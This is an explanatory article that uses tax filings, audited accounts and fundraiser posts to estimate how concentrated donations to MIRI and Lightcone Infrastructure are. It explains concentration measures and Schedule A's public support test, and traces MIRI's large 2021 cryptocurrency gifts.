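# Who funds MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure: what tax filings and fundraiser reports show about donor concentration

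## What is donor concentration, and why ask about it at MIRI and Lightcone?

Donor concentration is the degree to which an organisation's gifts come from a few givers. A charity that raises $2 million from one patron has the same income as one that raises it from ten thousand subscribers, but it can lose all of that money if one person stops giving. Economists have long measured how far a few firms dominate a market, and the same calculations work for donors.

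The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Lightcone Infrastructure are nonprofits with roots in Berkeley, California. Both are closely tied to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who found each other through Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and through LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009. MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, was founded in 2000, before that community formed, and Lightcone later grew out of the community. Both depend on donations, and a few very rich people supply much of the money in their field.

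### The two organisations

From 2000 to about 2022, MIRI worked mostly on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It now describes its main work as raising an alarm about the race to superintelligence. Its communications team has roughly seven full-time people, including Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and has spent most of its recent effort on the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A governance team drafts international agreements that could halt the race and takes them to policymakers. MIRI still does a small amount of technical research in-house. It reports spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and has a median budget of $8 million for 2026.

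MIRI has almost nothing to sell (even the book, a bestseller, cost far more to produce and promote than it earned), so it depends on gifts, which vary widely from year to year. Like most US tax-exempt organisations, it must file an annual return, Form 990, with the tax authority, the IRS, and show it to the public. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a free database of those returns, shows contributions of $25.8 million in 2021 and only $596,000 in 2024, a year in which MIRI spent $6.5 million. Investment income in 2024 was slightly larger than contributions. MIRI was living mostly on gifts from 2020 and 2021, which had been large enough that it ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025.

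Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs, builds things that others in AI safety and the rationalist community use. It maintains LessWrong, including the AI Alignment Forum, a section for research on keeping AI systems under control. It also owns Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that it renovated and now rents out for conferences and training programmes. In 2025 the team built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development, and worked with MIRI on the online materials for MIRI's book.

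Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue, cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million from customers. Donors covered the $400,000 gap, about $1.7 million for LessWrong and the other projects, and another $1 million of interest that Lightcone had deferred from the year before, for a total of about $3.1 million. Roughly half of Lightcone's gross income therefore came from renting out the venue, but it still depends on donors because hardly anything else it runs would exist without them. For the year ahead, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* put the need at about $2 million, most of it for LessWrong and adjacent projects.

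The team used to work under the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and accounts for money on behalf of a project that has no tax-exempt status or accounts of its own. Habryka explained the team's move to its own charity in an application on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. He gave a budget there of $2.7 million a year, after subtracting $1.6 million of expected income from Lighthaven.

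The new charity, Lightcone Infrastructure in Berkeley, is easy to confuse with Lightcone Foundation, a separate organisation in Sparks, Nevada. Their tax records can be told apart by Employer Identification Number (EIN), which the IRS uses to identify organisations. Lightcone Infrastructure's EIN is 92-0861538, according to its donation page and Charity Navigator's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc*, while Lightcone Foundation's is 92-0636259. According to Lucido's *Lightcone Foundation*, a profile drawn from the 2022 filing, the foundation exists to support the Future of Life Foundation, primarily by making grants, and had revenue of $163.3 million that year. Grantable, another site that summarises tax filings, lists one grant in 2022, of $10 million. Confusing the two organisations would cause a large error, because the foundation's 2022 revenue was more than fifty times what donors gave Lightcone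 Infrastructure in 2025.

### Effective altruist money

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose followers try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then to do it. Global health is one of its classic causes, and reducing the risk of a catastrophe from AI is another. The movement overlaps heavily with the rationalists on AI risk, where many people from both groups read the same forums, attend the same conferences and apply to the same funders.

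The largest of those funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its programmes range from a $165 million fund for countries that have lost foreign health aid to an open call for founders of new AI safety institutions. The other major funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who pays for most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends. In 2025 SFF recommended money for 89 organisations. The two sources often support the same groups, including AI safety groups outside the rationalist core. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by an AI safety research organisation, lists both Coefficient Giving and SFF among its principal supporters.

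Whether Tallinn's money counts as "effective altruist" is debatable. Someone who counts only Moskovitz and Tuna will find considerably less effective altruist money at these two organisations than someone who also counts Tallinn.

People ask about independence partly because of Lightcone's funding history. According to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, most of Lightcone's early funding came from Open Philanthropy and SFF, joined in 2022 by the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. Tallinn also lent the money for the hotel. A version of the same page includes the reasons Habryka, Lightcone's leader, gave for closing a shared office that the team ran in Berkeley. Even before FTX collapsed, he had come to doubt that the wider movement of effective altruists, alignment researchers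 and rationalists, whose funders had paid for most of Lightcone, was on track to solve the problems it had set itself.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, then stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million early in 2026. Decisions about one couple's fortune thus affected both rationalist institutions within a short time.

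One could conclude from this that both organizations survive only as long as a few billionaires choose to fund them. But they also have community support: roughly 350 people gave to MIRI's December 2025 campaign, and private individuals now provide most of Lightcone's donations. These two readings are compatible because they rely on different statistics about the same gifts, so it helps to specify which statistic each one uses.

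### Measuring concentration

Put the donors in order of size, so that the first gives *g*₁, the second *g*₂, and so on down to the last of *n* donors. Each donor's share is their giving divided by the total:

$$s_i = \frac{g_i}{G}, \qquad G = g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n$$

The largest-donor share is just *s*₁. The share of the top *k* donors adds up the first *k* shares:

$$C_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

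Both are easy to understand, and both ignore everything below the cut-off. A measure that uses the whole list is the sum of squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index when they apply it to firms. Its reciprocal is the effective number of donors:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{H}$$

*H* is the probability that two dollars drawn at random from the total, with the first put back before the second is drawn, came from the same donor. If *n* donors all give the same amount, each share is 1/*n*, *H* is also 1/*n*, and the effective number is *n*. If their gifts are unequal, the effective number is smaller than *n*. An effective number of 3 means that the money is as concentrated as if three donors had given equal amounts, however many actually gave.

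Computing *H* exactly takes every gift, and outsiders almost never have every gift. But the largest-donor share alone already confines the answer:

$$\frac{1}{s_1} \;\le\; N_{\text{eff}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{s_1^2}$$

The upper limit holds because *H* contains *s*₁² and everything else in it is positive. The effective number gets close to that limit when the remaining money comes from many tiny donors. The lower limit holds because no share exceeds *s*₁, so *H* cannot exceed *s*₁ times the sum of the shares, and that sum is 1. If we know only that the top donor gave half, we know the effective number is between 2 and 4.

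Breadth is separate from concentration. It covers the number of donors *n*, the mean gift *G*/*n*, and the median gift, which is the middle one when gifts are ranked by size. A few large cheques pull the mean far above the median, so the mean alone is a poor guide to what a typical donor gives.

A charity can have many donors and still get most of its money from a few. Suppose six donors give a charity $2 million in gifts of $1,000,000, $400,000, $250,000, $200,000, $100,000 and $50,000. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.015625, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.000625, which sum to 0.31875, and one divided by that sum is about 3.14. If 300 more people give $100 each, the number of donors rises from 6 to 306, but the same calculation gives only about 3.23.

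| | Six donors | The same six plus 300 small donors |
|---|---|---|
| Total given | $2,000,000 | $2,030,000 |
| Number of donors | 6 | 306 |
| Mean gift | $333,333 | $6,634 |
| Median gift | $225,000 | $100 |
| Largest-donor share | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Share of the top three | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.319 | 0.309 |
| Effective number of donors | 3.14 | 3.23 |

The donor count rises fifty-one-fold, but the effective number rises by only 3%, because a $100 gift adds almost nothing to the sum of squares. Small donors therefore affect the result only by making the total bigger. If they add a fraction *r* to what the large donors gave, the effective number grows by a factor of about (1 + *r*)², and here *r* is only 0.015. Doubling the effective number would take an *r* of about 0.41, or roughly $2,800 from each of the 300 small donors instead of $100.

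Three hundred small donors who care enough to give may still matter for a charity's legitimacy or its next campaign. But they can't replace the first donor on the list, and readers can't judge whether small donors could do so from a press release that leads with the donor count.

### Three choices that change the answer

To use the formulas, one has to choose the period, the denominator and what counts as one donor. Each choice can change the result by more than any real difference between two organisations.

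A hypothetical $500,000 gift to MIRI would have been 1.9% of the contributions ProPublica lists for 2021 and 84% of those for 2024. It would have been 1.4% of the total for 2020–2024, because 2021 alone brought in 70% of the money for that period. When an organisation receives a very large sum in one year and lives on it for the next four, a single year's percentage is close to meaningless as a measure of who funds it, and the longer period is a better guide. A single year is more informative when reserves are low and the next payroll depends on the next gift.

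A donor's records and a charity's may also place the same gift in different years. MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million in direct gifts to its December 2025 campaign. It later revised the figure to $1.8 million after recording under December the pledges, mailed cheques and employer matches that reached it in early 2026, which standard accounting allows.

A donor's share can be measured against gifts, total revenue or spending. In 2024, a $500,000 gift would have been 84% of MIRI's contributions, 33% of its revenue and 8% of its spending. Strictly, a largest-donor share is a share of gifts, but the share of spending is more practical because it shows how many months of work one person is paying for. Lightcone's revenue is much larger than its gifts because its venue also brings in income. A donor who supplied a fifth of its gifts in 2025 supplied only about a tenth of gifts and venue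 income combined.

Lightcone has further complications of this kind. It has become a fiscal sponsor itself, and in 2025 it took in around $1 million in donations for other people's projects, which pass through its accounts but don't pay for LessWrong or Lighthaven. In 2026 it also launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which wealthy funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, by the blogger thezvi, says that the organisers expected the first round to involve about $20 million and that the platform takes 3%. The fee on that sum would be $600,000, which would depend on large donors but would not be a gift from any of them.

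Deciding what counts as one donor is the hardest of the three. Moskovitz and Tuna share a fortune, a foundation and a grantmaking organisation, so a list of gifts could show them under four names. Tallinn can give directly or on SFF's recommendation. To judge a charity's independence, it makes sense to count each decision-maker as one donor, since a charity that loses a couple's goodwill will probably lose their foundation's support too. But records seldom group gifts this way. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor recommends grants from the account, but the sponsor is the legal giver, so one sponsor's name may stand for dozens of unconnected people. Form 990 has a schedule of large contributors, but a public charity may withhold their names. MIRI counted all the anonymous donors to its 2025 campaign as a single donor to keep its bookkeeping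 simple.

Measured donor concentration can depend on whether two large gifts came from the same person. Habryka's Manifund page lists 21 donations to Lightcone, from $10 to $50,000, without the donors' names. They total $190,720, with a median of $1,000 and a mean of about $9,100. If 21 different people made them, the effective number of donors is 5.6. But two of the gifts were for $50,000 each and arrived at around the same time. If the same person made both, the effective number drops to 3.2.

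Merging two donors with shares *a* and *b* always raises measured concentration, because it replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)², which is larger by 2*ab*. If a list includes every gift under its own giver's name, treating each name as a separate person therefore gives the lowest concentration the list could support, and merging all the names that might plausibly belong together gives the highest.

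## What can a Form 990 reveal about the largest donors?

The public version of Form 990 doesn't list donors' names, but some of its totals set limits on how much the largest donors can have given. These totals are in Part VIII, which covers revenue, and in three attachments: Schedule M for gifts other than cash, Schedule B for large contributors, and Schedule A, where a charity shows that enough of its support comes from the public. MIRI's returns are a better test of the form's usefulness than Lightcone's, because MIRI has filed since 2000 and Lightcone's charity is new.

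### Contributions and non-cash gifts

Line 1 of Part VIII sorts contributions into rows for federated campaigns (joint appeals such as workplace giving drives), membership dues, fundraising events, related organisations, government grants and everything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Form 990 for 2024 lists all $595,907 of its contributions in the last row. A reader can therefore rule out government grants, but can't tell whether the money came from a billionaire's foundation or from many people giving $50.

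The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's audited *Financial Statements* (2025) give slightly more detail, dividing the same money into $422,338 of "grants and contracts" and $173,568 of "contributions", so grants made up 71% of it. In 2023 they made up 77%, or $922,000 out of $1,200,992. The round figure of $922,000 suggests a few cheques from institutions, though that is a guess.

Part VIII also shows how much of the total was not cash, such as shares, cryptocurrency or property. For 2024 the figure is $9,998, which matches the donated cryptocurrency in the audited accounts. MIRI values cryptocurrency at its market price on the day of the gift, so the share of a year's giving that comes from a donor who gives cryptocurrency depends partly on that day's exchange rate.

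A charity that receives more than $25,000 of non-cash gifts in a year must also complete Schedule M, which lists each type of property, the number of gifts, their value and how the charity arrived at that value. Schedule M has no column for donors' names, but the number of gifts puts an upper limit on the number of donors. MIRI was below the threshold in 2022 and 2024. For 2021, Intellispect, a site that summarises tax filings, lists $20,584,938 of non-cash gifts to MIRI, which is 80% of all its contributions that year.

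Large gifts also appear on the balance sheet in Part X, which separates money that donors have restricted from money the charity can spend as it likes. At the end of 2021, $13,968,747 of MIRI's net assets carried donor restrictions, 47% of the total. At the end of 2024, the restricted balance was still $6,251,692. MIRI received $3.4 million in contributions from 2022 to 2024, so at least about $2.9 million of that balance must date from 2021 or earlier. The balance sheet doesn't identify the donors who set the restrictions.

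### The list of contributors

Schedule B is the obvious place to look for the largest donors. Under the general rule, a charity lists everyone who gave it $5,000 or more during the year. A charity that passes the one-third public support test, as MIRI does, can instead use a threshold of $5,000 or 2% of the year's contributions, whichever is greater. At most fifty contributors can each have given 2%, so these lists are short.

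The higher threshold varies widely from year to year. For MIRI, 2% of contributions was $515,426 in 2021, $31,971 in 2022 and $11,918 in 2024. A donor could have given MIRI $500,000 in 2021 without appearing on the list, but $12,000 would have been enough to be listed in 2024.

A public charity can withhold contributors' names and addresses from the public, but IRS rules require it to make contribution amounts and descriptions of non-cash gifts available for inspection unless they would clearly identify the contributor.

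Published copies of MIRI's returns disclose less about donors than the rules allow. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a profile built from IRS data, reproduces the fields of MIRI's 2022 return, but every field from Schedule B contains the word "RESTRICTED", including the amount and the contributor's number on the list. The copy of the 2024 return on MIRI's website skips Schedule B, going from Schedule A to Schedule C.

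A reader who wants the amounts could ask MIRI for a copy with only the names and addresses blacked out. One such page would show exactly what share of that year's contributions came from the largest legal donor. Without it, the best evidence on the form is a calculation that MIRI makes for a different purpose.

### How the public support test works

Schedule A exists to separate public charities from private foundations, which face stricter rules. MIRI claims public charity status as an organisation that normally receives a substantial part of its support from the government or the general public. To show this, it completes Part II of the schedule, which covers the latest five years. (Lightcone uses a different test.)

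The charity first adds up its contributions over the five years and calls the result line 4. It then adds investment income and certain other income to get total support, on line 11. Each private donor's five-year giving counts as public only up to 2% of total support. The charity adds up everything above that cap, for all the donors who exceeded it, and enters the sum on line 5. Subtracting line 5 from line 4 gives public support:

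$$P = \frac{G - E}{T}, \qquad E = \sum_{i} \max(0,\; g_i - 0.02\,T)$$

*G* is five-year contributions, *T* is total support, *E* is the excess on line 5, and *P* is the public support percentage. The sum includes only private donors. A charity passes the public support test if *P* is at least one third. If *P* is between 10% and one third, the charity can still qualify by making a case based on its particular circumstances.

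Suppose a charity has total support of $10 million, so the cap is $200,000. If a donor gave it $1 million over five years, $200,000 counts as public support and the remaining $800,000 is included in line 5.

The cap does not apply to money from a governmental unit or what the form calls a "publicly supported organization". Sponsors of donor-advised funds are normally public charities, so their grants count in full. If the donor in the example had given the same $1 million through a donor-advised fund, all of it would have counted as public support, and the charity's percentage would have been eight points higher, even though the same person had decided on the gifts.

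### Working backwards from line 5

Line 5 is a single total, with no indication of how many donors are in it. Even so, it limits what the largest of them can have given. These are the entries from MIRI's 2024 return, which covers 2020 to 2024:

| Schedule A, Part II | Five-year total |
|---|---|
| Contributions (*G*) | $16,327,484 |
| Investment income | $1,741,506 |
| Total support (*T*) | $18,068,990 |
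| Excess over the cap (*E*) | $4,378,600 |
| Public support (*G* − *E*) | $11,948,884 |
| Public support percentage | 66.13% |

The cap is 2% of total support:

$$c = 0.02 \times 18{,}068{,}990 \approx 361{,}380$$

Now suppose that *k* private donors gave more than the cap. Each of them gave $361,380 plus some excess, and their excesses add up to *E*, so together they gave *kc* + *E*. The largest of them can have given the most if there was only one, because then the whole excess belongs to that donor:

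$$g_{\max} \le c + E = 361{,}380 + 4{,}378{,}600 = 4{,}739{,}980$$

No capped donor therefore gave more than about $4.74 million over the five years. That is 26% of total support, or 29% of the contributions on the schedule.

There is also a limit on how many donors exceeded the cap, because together they can't have given more than MIRI received:

$$kc + E \le G \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le \frac{G - E}{c} = \frac{11{,}948{,}884}{361{,}380} \approx 33.06$$

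So there were at most 33 donors above the cap. If there were exactly 33, they gave an average of $494,065 each, and if there were fewer, the average was higher. The largest of these donors gave at least the average, so that donor gave between $494,065 and $4.74 million.

| | One donor above the cap | Thirty-three donors above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| What they gave together | $4,739,980 | $16,304,133 |
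| Average per donor above the cap | $4,739,980 | $494,065 |
| Left for everyone else | $11,587,504 | $23,351 |
| Public support percentage | 66.13% | 66.13% |

Neither column is likely to be true, but MIRI would have reported the same percentage whether 33 rich people gave nearly everything or one rich person gave 29% and thousands of others gave the rest.

These limits apply only to donors subject to the cap. The remaining $11.6 million in the left-hand column could have come from thousands of people, or all of it could have come through one sponsor of donor-advised funds. That sponsor would then be the largest legal donor, with 71% of the contributions, and none of its giving would count toward line 5. The $4.74 million is therefore an upper limit only on what the largest capped donor gave, and the largest donor overall could have given more.

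One can carry this through to the effective number of donors. At one extreme, two givers supplied everything, one with 29% and the other, an uncapped charity, with 71%:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.290^2 + 0.710^2} \approx 1.7$$

At the other extreme, twelve donors could have given about $726,000 each, with the remaining $7.6 million coming from tiny gifts. Each of the twelve would then have a share of about 4.45%, and the effective number of donors would be about 42. Any other number of donors above the cap gives a lower figure. MIRI's schedule is therefore consistent with an effective number from 1.7 to 42, so MIRI could depend on one or two donors or have its funding spread widely.

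### The missing $20 million

All of this applies only to the money on Schedule A, which leaves out more than half of what MIRI received between 2020 and 2024. The largest figure on the schedule for any year is $7.63 million, but MIRI's total revenue in 2021 was about $25.6 million.

The copy of the 2022 return on Civic Intelligence labels its entries by year, with $7,629,217 for 2020 and $5,307,865 for 2021. Comparing the schedule with the Part VIII contributions that ProPublica lists for each year shows where the gap is.

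| Year | Contributions in Part VIII | Counted on Schedule A | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,629,217 | $0 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $5,307,865 | $20,463,456 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,593,505 | $5,052 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,200,992 | $0 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $595,905 | $2 |
| Total | $36,795,994 | $16,327,484 | $20,468,510 |

The form tells charities to leave "unusual grants" out of the row for contributions, which also removes them from total support. An unusual grant is a large gift from a disinterested outsider who was attracted by the charity's public support. Its size must be unusual or unexpected, and large enough to hurt the charity's result on the public support test. The case for excluding a gift is weaker if the donor founded the charity, holds authority over it or has already provided a large part of its money.

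This rule reasonably keeps a small charity with hundreds of supporters from becoming a private foundation because a stranger left it a fortune. But it also removes the gifts that matter most to someone studying donor concentration.

The return for 2024 does not show whether MIRI treated any gifts in 2021 as unusual grants. Part VI of Schedule A, the space for notes, is blank, and the form does not require charities to explain unusual grants there. The numbers offer some clues, but the clues are not entirely consistent.

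The amount left out for 2021 is only $121,482 less than the $20,584,938 of non-cash gifts that MIRI received that year. One would expect a small difference like that if MIRI had excluded a few very large gifts of cryptocurrency as unusual grants and counted the smaller non-cash gifts as usual. Cash gifts in 2021 came to only $5.2 million, so at least $15.3 million of the excluded amount must have been non-cash.

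The 2022 figures suggest a more mundane explanation. The total on that year's Schedule A is $5,052 lower than the one in Part VIII, and MIRI received exactly $5,052 in non-cash gifts. That is too small to be an unusually large grant. Perhaps whoever prepared the returns at the time routinely left donated cryptocurrency off Schedule A but included donated shares, which would fit both years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* web page begins its list of largest contributors with an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in both 2018 and 2021. If the first gift was already a substantial part of MIRI's support, the second would be harder to call unusual.

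Unusual grants are still the more likely explanation for the $20 million, because there is no other basis on the form for leaving out a sum that large. This is an inference that MIRI's 2021 working papers would confirm or refute.

The omission had a large effect on the percentage. Including the missing money raises total support from $18.1 million to $38.5 million and the cap from $361,380 to about $771,000. If one private donor gave all of it, MIRI's public support for 2024 would have been between 32% and 44% instead of 66%. The low end applies if that donor was the only one above the original cap, and the high end applies if the donor was new and the higher cap eliminated everyone else's excess. At the bottom of the range, MIRI would have failed the one-third test and had to qualify based on its circumstances instead.

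The missing $20 million affects the estimate of donor concentration even more. If it all came from one donor, that donor supplied 56% of MIRI's contributions over the five years, and the effective number of donors was at most about 3.2. If the money is left out, the upper limit is 42. Contributions would be less concentrated if several donors gave the $20 million, but Schedule A can't show whether they did because it includes none of that money.

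### Why the percentage rises and falls

MIRI's public support percentage was 61.32% on its 2021 return, 60.05% for 2022, 74.27% for 2023 and 66.13% for 2024. The shift in the five-year window used to calculate the percentage explains the 2023 increase better than a sudden widening of MIRI's donor base would, since contributions fell by a quarter that year.

The five-year window on the 2022 return began in 2018. Over that period, MIRI had total support of $25,698,564 and an excess on line 5 of $9,164,859. The window on the 2023 return dropped 2018 and added 2023. The yearly figures for the new window add up to about $21.6 million in total support, and a public support percentage of 74.27% then implies an excess of about $4.2 million. The excess therefore fell by roughly $4.9 million when 2018 left the schedule.

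MIRI received $5.5 million in 2018. If both returns classified donors in the same way, a fall of that size in the excess means that at least $4.9 million of this money, or 89%, came from donors above the cap. (The cap also fell, which could only have increased the excess.) The percentage then went up because 2018, a year of concentrated giving, was too old to count. But if the later return treated some large funder as a public charity when the earlier one had treated it as a private donor, that change produced part of the jump. The percentage could have risen in either case without any new donors.

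The fall to 66.13% the following year is just as uninformative. The excess barely changed, at $4.4 million, but it became a larger share of the total because the window dropped 2019, which had $4.5 million of contributions, and added 2024, which had only $0.6 million.

A high percentage is therefore weak evidence of a broad donor base. A charity could report 100% with fifty donors who each gave exactly 2% of its support, or with one person who gave everything through a donor-advised fund. A low percentage is more informative, because a large excess on line 5 means that one or more private donors gave a great deal, though it doesn't show how many.

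MIRI's return for 2025 will probably appear in November 2026. An officer signed the 2022 return on 14 November 2023 and the 2024 return on 7 November 2025, both close to the extended filing deadline. The new return's window will drop 2020, the largest year on the current schedule, and add 2025, including the December fundraiser. The $20 million from 2021 will presumably stay off the schedule, although that year remains in the window. Moskovitz's $10 million came in 2026, so it should first affect the 2026 return, which MIRI will probably file in late 2027.

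## Who have MIRI's largest donors been?

The $20 million that MIRI left off Schedule A came from two gifts of cryptocurrency in 2021. An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI recorded at about $16.1 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave almost $4.4 million. The two gifts made up 79% of that year's contributions. MIRI announced them in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), which also mentions a grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2020. These were the three largest contributions that MIRI's research programme had ever received.

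### Nine years of gifts

The yearly totals in this table come from ProPublica, and the donors come from MIRI's 2021 announcement.

| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Largest donor in the announcement | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.28M | $2.36M | $1.76M | None | – |
| 2017 | $5.85M | $5.94M | $2.12M | Anonymous investor, $1.01M | 17% |
| 2018 | $5.52M | $5.71M | $3.66M | None | – |
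| 2019 | $4.55M | $4.76M | $6.05M | None | – |
| 2020 | $7.63M | $7.84M | $7.72M | Open Philanthropy, part of about $7.7M | Unknown |
| 2021 | $25.77M | $25.56M | $6.81M | Anonymous investor, $16.09M | 62% |
| 2022 | $1.60M | $1.91M | $5.33M | None | – |
| 2023 | $1.20M | $1.86M | $6.88M | None | – |
| 2024 | $0.60M | $1.53M | $6.51M | None | – |
| 2016–2024 | $54.99M | $57.46M | $46.84M | Anonymous investor, $17.10M | 31% |

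"None" means that the announcement gives no donor's amount for that year, so MIRI may still have had a dominant donor. The announcement leaves out some published grants, including Open Philanthropy's from 2016 and 2019. The Schedule A figures suggest that large private donors probably gave most of the money in 2018. Because the announcement is incomplete, the 17% for 2017 is also a minimum. Buterin had given MIRI more than $1 million before 2021, including major support in its 2017 fundraiser, and someone else may have given more than either of them.

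MIRI received 47% of its nine-year total in 2021. Over the nine years, it took in $10.6 million more than it spent, and it still held nearly all of that surplus in the bank or in shares when contributions largely stopped.

### The two cryptocurrency gifts

The anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, a token whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, a project behind a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed it to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 in 2025. Buterin gave 1,050 ether, Ethereum's own currency, worth $4,378,159. His gift arrived on 12 May 2021, the day before the announcement, and MIRI called it a surprise.

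MIRI's accounts put the investor's gift about half a million dollars above the sale price. A charity normally records such a gift in full when it receives it, at that day's market value, even if the donor wants the charity to spend it over several years. The part that the charity can't yet spend sits in a separate balance of restricted money, and each year's allowance moves out of that balance when it comes free. MIRI's *Independent Auditor’s Report for 2023* (2024) lists $11,085,297 of time-restricted money at the end of 2022. Two allowances had come free by then, so the balance must have started at:

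$$11{,}085{,}297 + 2 \times 2{,}500{,}000 = 16{,}085{,}297$$

Adding Buterin's $4,378,159 gives $20,463,456, exactly the amount missing from Schedule A for 2021. The starting balance is $492,468 higher than the sale price, apparently because the tokens lost about 3% of their value before MIRI sold them. MIRI reported a similar loss, $495,133, on sales of assets that year.

An exact match like this leaves little doubt about which gifts MIRI excluded. It doesn't prove that MIRI classed them as unusual grants.

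The anonymous investor's share of contributions in 2021 was 62.4%, using the recorded value, and Buterin's was 17.0%. Everyone else gave $5.3 million. If that remainder came entirely from tiny gifts, the effective number of donors for the year was:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.624^2 + 0.170^2} \approx 2.4$$

If one other donor gave the whole remainder, the figure is about 2.2. The range is narrow because two donors gave so much of the year's total that the distribution of the other gifts hardly affects the figure.

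### Open Philanthropy's grant

The announcement gives only the year and approximate size of Open Philanthropy's grant, not its term or the legal entity that paid it. MIRI's tax returns help identify both.

The grant was slightly larger than MIRI's total 2020 contributions of $7,629,217, so MIRI must have recorded part of it in a later year. If MIRI recorded half the grant in 2020 and half in 2021, Open Philanthropy supplied about 50% of contributions in 2020 and 15% in 2021. Other splits are possible, so the table has no percentage for 2020.

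If MIRI filled in Schedule A correctly, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, can't have paid the whole $7.7 million grant, though it is the obvious candidate. Apart from the two cryptocurrency gifts, the schedule includes practically everything MIRI received from 2020 to 2024, and no single private donor subject to the cap can have given more than $4.74 million of that total. At least about $3 million of the grant must therefore have come from another source. Ten or more private payers could have split the grant, but a public charity that sponsors donor-advised funds is a more likely source.

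For donor concentration, it makes more sense to count the grant as one decision by Open Philanthropy, whoever signed the cheques. The three large gifts then account for 77% of MIRI's contributions from 2020 to 2024, and the effective number of donors for those five years was at most about four:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{1}{0.437^2 + 0.209^2 + 0.119^2} \approx 4.0$$

Schedule A of the tax return is, on its own, consistent with any figure up to 42. Three amounts given in a blog post narrow that range much further.

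Open Philanthropy's total giving is less certain. MIRI wrote that the 2021 gift made the anonymous investor its largest supporter of all time. The investor had given about $16.6 million, counting the tokens at their sale price and the $1.01 million from 2017, so Open Philanthropy must have given less than that by May 2021. Its gifts up to then therefore equaled 14% to 30% of everything MIRI raised from 2016 to 2024. At the high end of that range, Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, would have given nearly as much as the investor.

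### Grants after 2021

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can't have given MIRI money on that scale in the following years. From 2022 to 2024, MIRI recorded $2,280,565 in grants and contracts from all sources, which is the most SFF can have given it over those three years, assuming MIRI recorded SFF's money as grants. A single SFF grant before May 2021 could have been larger than that total, but not larger than Buterin's gift.

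Some of the money from these years wasn't for MIRI's own work. In 2023, donors placed restrictions on $921,000 of the $922,000 MIRI received in grants. The time-restricted balance fell that year by exactly the anonymous investor's annual allowance of $2.5 million, so none of the new money went there. The accounts list only two other restricted balances: $5,400 for "AI safety retraining" and a larger one for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. The AI Impacts balance fell from $489,315 to $416,870. Those figures would fit if all $921,000 was for AI Impacts and it spent about $993,000 during the year, but some of the grants could have been for another purpose that MIRI completed before December.

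If the restricted grants did go to AI Impacts, MIRI raised only $279,992 for everything else in 2023 and $285,907 in 2024. The largest donors in those years may have had little interest in funding MIRI itself.

MIRI also had free office space in Berkeley in 2023, which the auditors valued at $224,584. That is 80% of the contributions other than grants listed in that year's accounts, though Form 990 doesn't count the space as a contribution. The accounts don't name the provider, but if it was one person or organisation, that supporter could have been more valuable to MIRI in 2023 than any individual who gave money.

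### An old gift paying for current work

The largest donor's share for each year is calculated from the gifts MIRI received that year, and after 2021 those gifts paid for very little of MIRI's work. The anonymous investor doesn't appear in the contributions for 2022, 2023 or 2024, but another $2.5 million of the investor's money became available to spend in each of those years. That was more than all other donors combined gave MIRI in any of the three years.

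| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets at year end | $29.61M | $23.76M | $19.66M | $15.24M |
| All donor-restricted money | $13.97M | $11.58M | $9.01M | $6.25M |
| Remainder of the 2021 token gift | $13.59M | $11.09M | $8.59M | $6.09M |
| Remainder as a share of net assets | 46% | 47% | 44% | 40% |
| Year's allowance as a share of expenses | 37% | 47% | 36% | 38% |

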